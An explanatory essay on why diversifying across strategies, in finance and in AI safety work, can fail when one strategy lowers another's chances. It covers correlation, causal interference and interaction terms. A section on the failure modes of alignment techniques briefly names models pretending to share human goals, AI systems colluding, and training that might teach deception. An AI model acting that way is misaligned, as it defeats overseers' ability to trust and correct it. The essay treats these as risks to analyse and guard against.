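# Why diversification can fail when strategies change each other's odds

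## What diversification does and what it assumes

Diversification means spreading money or effort over several bets. The best-known theory of it comes from finance, where an investor divides savings among shares, bonds and property so that one bad holding cannot ruin the whole. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the idea. They fear that AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. They disagree about what would prevent it, so backing several approaches at once seems sensible.

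Here, a strategy is any course of action that someone can fund or pursue and that has some chance of achieving its aim. One example is technical alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Other people organise petitions and protests to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Some work with the companies that build those systems, testing models before release and advising on precautions. Others try to keep a country or company they consider comparatively careful ahead of its rivals. A portfolio is the set of strategies that people pursue at the same time, whether or not one person chose them all. A foundation could form a portfolio by dividing its budget among these four strategies, and so could four separate groups that each back one.

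Economists built the theory of diversification for cases where buying one asset doesn't affect the returns on another. Buying a few shares in a railway, for example, does not make a mining company less profitable. How well the theory applies to strategies depends on how they affect one another. A protest outside an AI laboratory may well change what the laboratory is willing to discuss with the safety researchers it has invited in.

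### Variance and correlation

Modern portfolio theory starts from Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return alone, because an investor following it would put everything into the security with the highest expected return and never have reason to prefer a diversified portfolio. Since people do diversify, and sensibly, he proposed that investors weigh expected return against variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value. In his sense, a portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio offers lower variance without giving up expected return, or higher expected return without adding variance.

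The expected return of a portfolio is the weighted average of the expected returns of its assets, so mixing assets with the same expected return leaves it unchanged. The portfolio's variance also depends on how the assets move together. For two assets i and j, the covariance is σᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of asset i (the square root of its variance) and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1. If Xᵢ is the share of the money in asset i, the variance of the portfolio is the sum of XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ over all i and j, including i = j.

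Take n assets with equal shares of 1/n, the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between any two. The n pairings of an asset with itself contribute σ²/n. The n(n − 1) pairings of different assets contribute the rest:

variance = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

Suppose σ, the standard deviation of each asset, is 20%. Ten uncorrelated assets together have a variance of 0.04/10 = 0.004, or a standard deviation of 6.3%. With a correlation of 0.3, the second part of the formula adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.0108 to the variance, and the standard deviation is 12.2%. Adding more assets of the same kind lowers it only slightly. As n grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ², so the standard deviation cannot fall below 11.0%.

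Finance theory allows for correlated assets. Markowitz wrote that security returns are "too intercorrelated" for diversification to remove all variance, and he built his method around the correlations. He thought a portfolio of sixty railway securities was less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. An investor who knows the correlations can enter them in the formula for portfolio variance and choose securities accordingly.

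Markowitz notes in a footnote that his results depend on anticipated returns being "independent of the particular investor's portfolio". The footnote belongs to his discussion of the simple expected-return rule, but he kept the same assumption in the rest of the paper. The investor has fixed beliefs about expected returns and covariances and chooses only the share Xᵢ of the portfolio to put in each asset, and no purchase changes what any asset will earn.

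The matching premise for strategies, called "fixed odds" here, is that a strategy's chance of success does not depend on which other strategies people pursue. Fixed odds can hold however correlated the strategies are. For instance, two alignment techniques may tend to fail together because they share a failure mode, even though neither makes the other less likely to succeed.

A little algebra shows what goes missing when the premise is false. Let Xᵢ now stand for the amount of money in asset i and μᵢ for its expected return per unit. With fixed returns, one more unit in asset j adds μⱼ to the expected return of the portfolio. If returns depend on the holdings, the extra unit adds

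μⱼ + Σᵢ Xᵢ(∂μᵢ/∂Xⱼ)

where the sum is the effect of the purchase on everything in the portfolio, asset j included. That sum can be negative and large enough to turn a good asset into a bad purchase. A table of correlations does not contain it, since correlations describe how returns vary together under given holdings and the sum describes how returns change when the holdings do.

### When traders move the odds

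A private investor can usually ignore the extra sum, because one small purchase barely affects the market. Financial markets have run into trouble when investors were large enough, or similar enough to one another, to change the outcomes they were betting on. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) define endogenous risk as risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies from within. It arises when people's reactions to their surroundings change those surroundings.

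Danielsson and Shin open with the example of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to sway violently within moments of opening on 10 June 2000 and then stayed closed for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons, left and then right, completing one cycle per second. If a thousand people walk at random, the pushes should roughly cancel, and the chance that everyone falls into step seems to be the product of a thousand small numbers. But when a gust moved the bridge, everyone shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further and made everyone shift again. In later tests, the engineers found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge and rose sharply with ten more. Danielsson and Shin say that once this feedback is included, the probability of everyone walking in step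 is close to one.

"Endogenous Risk" compares ordinary risk management to roulette, where no bet affects the wheel, and argues that a market in crisis is more like poker. One of its three financial cases is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds then used portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling shares as prices fall and buying them back as prices rise. This can work well for a single small fund, but it failed in 1987 because so many funds were using it. Before the crash, about $100 billion was managed under formal programmes of this kind, around 3% of the market's value. Between 14 and 16 October the market fell by around 10%, and the funds' models called for sales of around $12 billion, of which the funds had carried out only about $4 billion. When trading opened on Monday 19 October, the remaining sell orders were waiting, and much of the market stopped functioning.

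Danielsson and Shin argued from historical episodes and official reports, without a statistical test, so their paper is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how much of the crash it caused. They also limited their claim, accepting that it is appropriate to treat risk as coming from outside the market when traders hold diverse opinions and positions. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010), a later formal treatment, describes market risk as a fixed point, meaning the level of risk that traders bring about when they perceive that same level and act on it.

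The funds that lost money in the week of 6 August 2007 were highly diversified, with portfolios that may contain several hundred positions. They ran long/short market-neutral strategies, using computer models to choose some shares to buy and others to sell short (borrow and sell, in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), in amounts that should cancel out general market movements. Many of these funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, although the overall market barely moved and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. The press later reported losses for the month of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable of them. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Under a bell curve such a move should practically never happen, which suggests that the estimated odds were wrong.

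In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) tried to reconstruct the week without access to the funds' trading records. They simulated a simple, similar strategy that each day buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better, with equal dollar amounts on each side. The simulation reproduced the losses. From this and hedge-fund data, they proposed that at least one large fund or trading desk had quickly sold off a portfolio of this type, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage credit. The selling moved prices against everyone who held similar positions. Other funds then cut their holdings to limit the damage, which moved prices further. On Friday 10 August, prices recovered much of the lost ground, as one would expect if forced selling had pushed them away from their normal levels.

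On this account, the portfolios that most resembled the one being sold lost the most. Holding hundreds of positions gave little protection because many others held the same ones. Khandani and Lo also tested the strategy over August 1998, when the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was in crisis, and found no sign of stress. They thought part of the reason for the difference was that, by 2007, many more funds and far more money had entered the same trades, profits per trade had shrunk, and funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. They called all of this tentative and based on indirect evidence. Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used transactions data. It kept the main explanation but dated the start earlier, with a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening of trading on 6 August. It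 added that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn capital starting on 8 August.

Banks can become fragile together with no panic selling at all, simply by each diversifying in the same way. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification lowers each bank's own chance of failure while making it more likely that banks fail at the same time. His model has two banks and two independent assets, and the value of each asset is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum s. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than a threshold d. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, set out the formulas. With d at one fifth of s, they give these figures:

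| | Each bank holds one asset | Each bank holds half of both |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 20% | 8% |
| At least one bank fails | 36% | 8% |
| Both banks fail | 4% | 8% |

After mixing, the two banks hold the same portfolio, so they survive or fail together. Mixing is better if only the number of failures matters, since the expected number drops from 0.4 to 0.16. But a joint failure may do more harm than two separate ones, because no healthy bank remains to take over the failed bank's business. Suppose each failure counts as a loss of 1 and a joint failure adds an extra loss of C. Mixing half and half is then worse than not mixing if C exceeds 6, and no amount of mixing helps if C exceeds 15. This agrees with Wagner's conclusion that the best degree of diversification can be arbitrarily low.

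Cadenas and colleagues accepted the probabilities but objected to how risk was measured. Banks and regulators commonly use value at risk, the loss that a position will exceed only with some small chosen probability. By that measure, the extra danger disappears for the two banks' combined position, because together they own one unit of each asset before and after mixing. The objection is sound if one bank's surplus can cover the other's shortfall, as it would if they merged. It is weaker if the banks stay separate, and weaker still for strategies against a catastrophe, where the main concern is usually whether at least one of them works.

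The assumption fails differently here than it did in 1987 and 2007. In Wagner's model, the two assets earn the same returns whoever holds them, but the banks' choices change the correlation between the banks. A regulator who measured that correlation before the banks diversified would find zero and wrongly expect it to stay at zero afterward.

### Why a funder indifferent to risk may still spread money

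An investor dislikes variance because losing their savings would hurt more than doubling them would help. A philanthropist may instead be risk-neutral, caring only about expected impact, and so be indifferent between a 10% chance of saving a thousand lives and saving a hundred for certain. Under the rule Markowitz rejected for investors, which is to maximize expected return, such a funder should put everything into the single best option.

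That conclusion also needs his stated premise that the return on each unit of money in a security does not depend on how much money is in it. For grants this is usually false. The first million dollars given to a neglected field pays for its most promising people and projects, and the tenth million pays for what is left. Suppose the expected impact of giving x million dollars is 3√x for one strategy and 2√x for another, and the funder has 13 million. Giving it all to the better strategy yields 10.8 units of impact. Giving 9 million to the better one and 4 million to the weaker yields 9 + 4 = 13. The best split is generally the one where the last dollar does equal good in both places, as it does here. The argument matters less for a small donor, whose gift barely changes the returns in either field and who may do best to give all of it wherever the next dollar does most. Diminishing returns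 come from the effect of a strategy's budget on that same strategy, so they are consistent with fixed odds.

A risk-neutral funder can also have reason to fund approaches based on rival hypotheses. Suppose one approach to making AI safe can work only if future systems resemble present ones, which the funder thinks is 60% likely, and another can work only if they do not. When its hypothesis is true, a team on either approach succeeds half the time, independently of other teams. A single team therefore has a 30% chance of success with the first approach and a 20% chance with the second. If the funder can pay for two teams and needs at least one success, putting both on the first approach gives a 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% chance, while putting one on each gives 30% + 20% = 50%. The second team adds more on the weaker approach because it can succeed only when the first team cannot.

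Krakovna gave an early statement of this reasoning in AI safety in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute. Nobody knows how advanced AI systems will be designed, so she sorted research groups by what they assume. Researchers in industry tended to expect future systems to resemble present ones, so they ran experiments on present ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked mainly on theory, assumed less resemblance. She argued that a line of research is worth having if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and she defended the institute's controversial work because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She advised grantmakers to keep widening the range, and mentioned the idea of holding a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check.

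Krakovna was writing about research groups, for which fixed odds are a fair approximation. A failed proof at one institute seldom lowers the chance that an experiment at another succeeds, although the two may compete for staff and money. But protest campaigns, partnerships with laboratories and efforts to keep one country ahead all act on the same politicians, companies and voters, so a funder who adds them to the portfolio can no longer assume that the odds are fixed.

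## Correlation and causal influence are different problems

When people call two strategies "not independent", they may mean that the strategies are correlated, tending to succeed or fail together because something else affects both, or that pursuing one changes the other's chance of success, which is causal influence. Markowitz built correlation into his theory. A high correlation can make an extra strategy useless, but correlation alone cannot make it harmful if one success is enough and the extra strategy uses no resources. Causal influence can make it harmful even under those conditions, because pursuing the extra strategy can lower the other's chance of success.

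### Three definitions

Call the strategies A and B. Their successes are independent if

P(both succeed) = P(A succeeds) × P(B succeeds)

If the successes of strategies A and B are independent, learning that A has succeeded doesn't change the probability that B succeeds. The successes are positively correlated if the probability that both succeed is larger than the product of their individual probabilities, and negatively correlated if it is smaller.

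Correlation often comes from a shared cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with Hans Reichenbach's example of two actors who often eat at the same restaurant. On 10% of nights the food is tainted, and each actor then has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights the chance is 10%. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Once we know whether the food was tainted, knowing that one actor is ill doesn't help predict whether the other is.

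On nights when the leading man is ill, the leading lady is ill 43% of the time (0.073/0.17). If a rival drugged him to make him sick, her chance of illness would stay at 17%, because his illness doesn't affect her. The observed 43% includes the effect of the shared meals, while the 17% is her chance of illness after an intervention, a change that someone imposes from outside.

The philosopher Woodward (2007) defines causation through interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would leave X and Y correlated. He has to restrict what counts as an intervention, as his barometer example shows. Falling air pressure changes a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so anyone who changed the reading by changing the air pressure would find it correlated with storms, although barometers do not cause storms. A proper intervention changes the reading without changing the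 air pressure.

The causal influence of A on B is then

P(B succeeds | do(A)) − P(B succeeds | do(no A))

where "do" means that someone settles the matter by intervention, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether A goes ahead. Observed frequencies can give a different answer because people do not toss coins. They may launch a protest campaign when the public is already alarmed about AI, and that alarm may also help B. For two strategies, fixed odds means that the influence is zero in both directions.

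Correlation relates two outcomes, while influence relates a decision to an outcome. A can therefore harm B whether or not A itself succeeds.

Car engineers have separate names for the two problems. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of an international safety standard, calls failures dependent if the chance that they happen together differs from the product of their separate chances. It distinguishes common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts, from cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another's. Water that floods a compartment and ruins two control units is a common cause. A faulty program that corrupts data another program needs could start a cascade. The standard also states that diverse designs do not guarantee independence.

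exida, a company that certifies safety-critical products, explains that two parts have "freedom from interference" if no cascading failure between them violates a safety goal. Independence also requires that no common cause failure does so. Leeman, Degoul and Chaussis (2009), in *Independence and Non-interference*, accordingly describe absence of interference as less demanding than independence. Fixed odds resembles this weaker condition, since it permits shared causes and excludes harm from one strategy to another.

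A strategy can harm another even when it goes exactly to plan, whereas a cascade in a car starts when something breaks. Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. One of his reasons was social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to cover for them. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates at real sites.

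### Shared failures among alignment techniques

AI developers increasingly describe safety as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that if some fail, others remain. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked to what extent these layers fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failure, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the other nine techniques add no protection and the chance is still 10%.

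To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven failure modes. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Their list was:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals ("deceptive alignment").
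- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

They then judged, from published research and their own reasoning, which failure modes apply to each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
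|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system gives the ratings, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
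| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger model learns from the combined work | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques in the table are cheap but share five failure modes, so Dung and Mai consider relying on them alone risky. Dangerous generalization from training affects every technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the other problems, but competing companies are unlikely to accept their cost. Debate and representation engineering looked promising as a pair because, according to the table, they share only dangerous generalization as a failure mode. Dung and Mai advise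 researchers to favour techniques that fail under unusual conditions, often even over more reliable techniques whose failures are more correlated with the rest.

These are judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory. A funder who knows that two techniques share a failure mode still does not know how likely that condition is, or how often each technique would fail if it arose, so they cannot calculate a correlation from the table. The table also conflicts with the discussion in places. For example, deceptive alignment is not a failure mode of iterated amplification in the table, but according to the discussion, systems trained this way may be prone to it.

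*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus of 48 programs that five coding agents wrote to a single specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. They found substantial common-mode failure, meaning that programs failed in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that also holds for safety techniques that use one AI system to check another, the layers may become less independent over time.

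None of this shows that one technique lowers another's chance of working. Dung and Mai treat that possibility separately, as a matter of compatibility. Learning from human or AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering are easy to combine with today's training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, which is not how developers train leading models now. Dung and Mai therefore recommend combining debate with representation engineering only if the two prove compatible. They also mention a concern that combining representation engineering with training might teach a model to deceive more effectively. That would be causal influence if the model could then also deceive the human raters on whom another technique depends.

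### Why correlation alone cannot make an extra strategy harmful

Suppose A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 40% chance. One success is enough, and adding A costs nothing. The chance of at least one success is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both)

where the last term corrects for counting joint successes twice. If the successes are independent, both happen 12% of the time and the total is 30% + 40% − 12% = 58%.

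With fixed odds, correlation can change only the chance that both strategies succeed. That chance is at most 30%, because A succeeds only 30% of the time. The total chance that at least one succeeds therefore ranges from 40%, if A succeeds only when B does, to 70%, if they never succeed together. Since B alone gives 40%, adding A cannot lower the total, however the two are correlated.

Now suppose that pursuing A cuts B's chance to 10%, and that the successes are independent once both strategies are running. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, which is worse than pursuing B alone. The correlation between the two successes is zero, so someone who measured it with both strategies running would not detect the harm A does to B.

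To find the break-even point, let b be B's chance once A is under way. A does net harm if

0.3 + 0.7b < 0.4

which gives b < 1/7, or about 14%. More generally, if A's chance is a and B's chance without A is b₀, A does net harm only if b is below (b₀ − a)/(1 − a). When A is at least as likely to succeed as B was, this threshold is zero or negative, and A cannot do net harm even if it ruins B completely.

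| B's chance with A under way | Total if successes are independent | Total under any correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (fixed odds) | 58% | 40% to 70% |
| 30% | 51% | 30% to 60% |
| 20% | 44% | 30% to 50% |
| 14.3% | 40% | 30% to 44.3% |
| 10% | 37% | 30% to 40% |

A funder who ignores interference could add A expecting the total to rise to 58%, and end up with 37%. But interference alone is not a reason to reject A. If A halves B's chance to 20%, the total is still 44%, four points better than B alone. In this example, A does net harm only if it cuts B's chance by almost two thirds. Similarly, a critic who argues that a protest campaign was a mistake because it made partnerships with AI laboratories harder has to show that it made them much harder.

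The 14% figure depends on the successes being independent. If the two strategies never succeed together, B's chance can fall to 10% before there is any net harm. If their successes overlap as much as possible, A adds nothing to offset the damage, so any fall in B's chance is a net loss. High correlation is therefore harmless by itself but makes interference more dangerous.

In all these cases, B is needed only if A fails, so the total chance of success depends on A's chance and on how often B succeeds after A has been tried and has failed. Trying A does net harm exactly when B's chance after that failure is below one in seven. With fixed odds it can never be that low, because B succeeds in 40 cases out of 100 and at most 30 of those can coincide with a success of A. That leaves at least 10 successes among the 70 cases where A fails, which is one in seven. A shared cause can lower B's chance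 to that threshold, but only influence can lower it further.

### When both must succeed, or failure leaves damage

Some plans work only if two strategies both succeed. A law requiring companies to use a safety technique achieves little if no technique works, and a technique may achieve little if no company has to use it. With the same fixed odds, the chance that both succeed is 12% if they are independent and anywhere from zero to 30% if they are correlated. Positive correlation helps such a plan, so a funder who chose strategies with unrelated prospects would make it less likely to work than one who chose strategies that tend to succeed together.

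When a plan needs both A and B to succeed, any interference that lowers B's chance lowers the plan's chance in the same proportion. If A has a 30% chance and cuts B's from 40% to 10%, the chance that both succeed drops from 12% to 3%. Giving up A would reduce it to zero, so the plan never does better without A unless something else can do A's job. A substitute with a 20% chance of success that leaves B at 40% would raise the plan's chance from 3% to 8%.

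Lasting damage changes the result even when the odds are fixed and one success is enough. Suppose a failed attempt at A does lasting harm worth a fraction d of the value of success. If A and B succeed independently, adding A raises the chance of success by 18 points, but A fails 70% of the time. Adding A is then a net loss if 0.7d exceeds 0.18, which happens when the damage is worth more than about a quarter of the value of success. If A succeeds only where B does, adding it doesn't raise the chance of success, so any lasting damage makes it a bad choice.

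A's failure may instead lower B's later chance of success. For example, legislators who have voted down one AI bill may be unwilling to consider another for years. The one-in-seven rule then applies directly, because it already concerns B's chance after A has failed.

### Strategies that harm each other but seem to thrive together

Public concern about AI can hide the harm two strategies do to each other, because it makes them tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose concern is high half the time and low the other half. Strategies A and B, if pursued alone, each succeed 60% of the time when concern is high and 20% when it is low. Pursuing both lowers each strategy's chance of success by ten percentage points, to 50% and 10%. At a given level of concern, whether A succeeds is independent of whether B does.

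When both strategies are under way, each succeeds 30% of the time on average. Both succeed in 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 13% of cases, compared with 9% if they were independent. Their successes are positively correlated even though each strategy harms the other. Public concern is a common cause, like the tainted food in Reichenbach's example, and its effect on both strategies is strong enough to hide the harm.

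Records of when people pursued A can be even more misleading. Take 100 periods of high concern and 100 of low concern, with B under way in all of them. People launch A in 80 of the high-concern periods and 20 of the low-concern ones. B then succeeds as follows:

| | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| High concern | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Low concern | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
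| All periods | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

A lowers B's chance of success by 10 points at each level of concern, although it seems to raise that chance by 14 points in the bottom row. If a coin toss had decided whether A went ahead, B would have succeeded 30% of the time with A and 40% without, so A's causal influence is −10 points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a shared cause produces a version of it.

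Adding A is still worthwhile here if one success is enough. The chance that at least one strategy succeeds averages 47% (75% when concern is high and 19% when it is low), compared with 40% for B alone.

An analyst can recover A's true influence on B by comparing periods with the same level of concern, if nothing else affects both the decision to pursue A and B's prospects. The comparison also assumes that A does not change the level of concern. A protest campaign may well raise concern, which would help B even as the interference hurts it. Comparing only periods of equal concern would leave out that benefit and make A look more harmful to B than it is.

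## What a negative interaction term measures

If A has a 30% chance of success and B a 40% chance, a funder might hope that pursuing both would yield 70%. The interaction term is the gap between that simple sum and what the pair delivers. In general, let V be a value function, a rule that assigns a value to every set of strategies someone might pursue. The interaction term for A and B is

I = V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither)

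where V(A) is the value when people pursue A without B, and V(neither) is the value when they pursue nothing. The last term is there because V(A) and V(B) both include whatever would have happened anyway, so subtracting both removes it twice.

The same formula can be rearranged as [V(A and B) − V(B)] − [V(A) − V(neither)], which is what A adds when B is already under way minus what A adds alone. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses it to measure how two features of an input jointly affect a machine learning model's prediction. A negative value means that each feature contributes less when the other is present. However, a strategy can contribute less to the total while still working just as well.

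### Overlap and interference

Suppose that one success is enough, so that value is the chance that at least one strategy succeeds and V(neither) is zero. With fixed odds and independent successes, the pair from the earlier example has a 58% chance, and the interaction term is

0.58 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0 = −0.12

The missing 12 points are overlap, the cases in which both strategies succeed and the second success adds nothing. Neither strategy harms the other here. When the odds are fixed and one success is enough, the interaction term equals minus the chance that both succeed, so it is negative for any two strategies that sometimes succeed together.

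If pursuing A cuts B's chance to 10%, the pair has a 37% chance and the term falls to −0.33. Overlap accounts for −0.12 of this, and the other −0.21 is interference. A takes 30 points off B's chance, but the loss matters only in the 70% of cases where A fails, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In symbols, if A's chance is a, B's chance alone is b₀ and B's chance with A under way is b, then

I = −ab₀ − (1 − a)(b₀ − b)

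where −ab₀ is the overlap and the rest is interference. The formula assumes that the successes are independent and that B does not affect A.

The split depends on the convention of measuring overlap at the odds the strategies would have had without interference. If we measured overlap at the lowered odds, where both succeed only 3% of the time, it would be −0.03 and interference would be −0.30. The conventional split, −0.12 for overlap and −0.21 for interference, is more useful to a funder because 21 points is the difference between the 58% they would expect under fixed odds and the 37% they get.

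Different mixes of overlap and interference can produce the same interaction term. A term of −0.30 could be pure overlap, where both strategies have fixed odds and A succeeds only when B does. It could also combine −0.12 of overlap with −0.18 of interference, where the strategies are independent but running A cuts B's chance to one in seven. Either way, the pair has the same 40% chance as B alone. If the term is pure overlap, the funder should look for a strategy that succeeds in other circumstances than B does. If there is interference, it may be enough to run A in a way that reduces B's chance less. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), another paper on explaining model predictions, equates a negative interaction with redundancy, which would overlook interference between strategies.

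Strategies can also harm each other when the interaction term is positive. If a plan needs both strategies to succeed, each is worth nothing alone, so the term equals the chance that both succeed. If interference cuts that chance from 12% to 3%, the pair loses three quarters of its value, but the term is still positive, at +0.03.

### Diminishing returns, complements and net harm

Mathematicians call a value function submodular if it has diminishing returns. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines this to mean that adding an item to a set raises the value by at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. For two strategies, the interaction term is therefore zero or negative.

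Returns can diminish even when every addition helps a little. *Submodularity in Action* (2020) treats monotonicity, the property that enlarging a set never lowers its value, as separate from diminishing returns. Its example is the area that a group of sensors covers. A new sensor may cover ground that others already cover, but it doesn't reduce the total area covered. Many submodular functions are not monotone, so adding an item can lower the total.

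The opposite of submodularity is supermodularity, which economists use to describe complements. In *Complementarities and Systems*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) call activities complements if doing more of some raises the returns to doing more of the others. They use the idea to explain why foreign firms often failed when they copied single features of Japanese business. Each feature worked well alongside the rest of the Japanese system, but adopting only some of them could leave a firm worse off. So an addition can lower the total even when the interaction term is positive, if it comes without its complements.

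In the table below, the interaction term is the third column minus the second. All figures are in percentage points, and the last row is an invented case of the kind Milgrom and Roberts describe.

| Case | A adds alone | A adds with B under way | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough, fixed odds | +30 | +18 | −12 |
| One success is enough, A cuts B's chance to 10% | +30 | −3 | −33 |
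| Both must succeed, fixed odds | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Both must succeed, A cuts B's chance to 10% | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Each does harm alone, and together they break even | −5 | +5 | +10 |

If A helps on its own, adding it to B lowers the total only when the interaction term is negative and larger in magnitude than A's solo gain. In the one-success example, the term must be below −30 points. Interference makes it −33, so the total drops three points, from 40% to 37%.

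Something close to the last row has occurred in real firms. Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, describe a study of American workplaces in which Cappelli and Neumark found that job rotation and self-managed teams benefited from each other. But each practice lowered productivity on its own, and adopting both had no significant overall effect. So anyone who claims that two strategies are complements still has to show that the pair is worth pursuing.

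### The choice of baseline and scale

Whether −0.12 counts as an interaction depends on the definition of "no interaction". Under the formula for I, strategies do not interact when their contributions add up. Researchers who test drug combinations have argued for decades about the right definition, and *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) compares the two main candidates.

Bliss independence treats the drugs as acting separately. If they kill fractions y₁ and y₂ of the cells when given alone, the expected effect of the combination is y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives Bliss's own example of an organism that dies from two poisons, which may attack different vital systems. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent strategies succeeds. Against this baseline, the interaction is zero in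 the fixed-odds example and −0.21 in the example with interference. The −0.21 measures only the interference, because the baseline already subtracts the overlap.

That seems to make Bliss the better baseline for detecting harm, but only if the successes would have been independent. If A succeeds only when B does, the pair has a 40% chance of success under fixed odds. Bliss predicts 58%, and the difference of −0.18 looks like interference when there is none.

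Loewe additivity starts from doses. Let D₁ be the dose of drug 1 that would produce the combined effect alone, and D₂ the equivalent dose of drug 2. Doses x₁ and x₂ do not interact if

x₁/D₁ + x₂/D₂ = 1

so half of one sufficient dose plus half of the other should be just sufficient. Supporters of this baseline appeal to a "sham experiment", in which a researcher unknowingly combines a drug with itself. Suppose one dose kills 10% of the cells and two doses kill 60%. Bliss predicts 19% for the two doses, so the drug appears to boost itself. If one dose kills 40% and two kill 50%, Bliss predicts 64%, and the drug appears to work against itself. Loewe gives the right answer in both cases.

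Making two grants to the same campaign under different names would be a sham experiment. The Bliss baseline could then show an interaction between the campaign and itself, when the real cause is how the campaign's chance of success depends on its budget. The Loewe baseline avoids this mistake but requires knowing this relationship for every strategy, and funders seldom do. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a review of antibiotic combinations, concludes that neither baseline applies universally, because each relies on assumptions about how the drugs act.

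Researchers at a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed only that anyone claiming synergy should name the baseline. Tang and colleagues point out that the same combination can be synergistic by one baseline and antagonistic by the other, and that researchers tend to favour the one with the lower expected effect because it makes synergy easier to find. Someone who wants to show that protests damage partnerships with AI laboratories may be tempted to use the higher baseline, the full 70%, and call any shortfall damage.

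Tang and colleagues propose calling a combination antagonistic only if it does worse than the better of the two drugs alone. By that rule, the pair with a 37% chance is antagonistic, because B alone has 40%. If A cut B's chance only to 30%, the pair would have a 51% chance. They would class that pair as non-interacting, as long as the Loewe model also predicted more than 51%, even though A had cut B's chance by a quarter. A funder can use the rule to check whether a pair beats its better member, but it is a poor test for interference.

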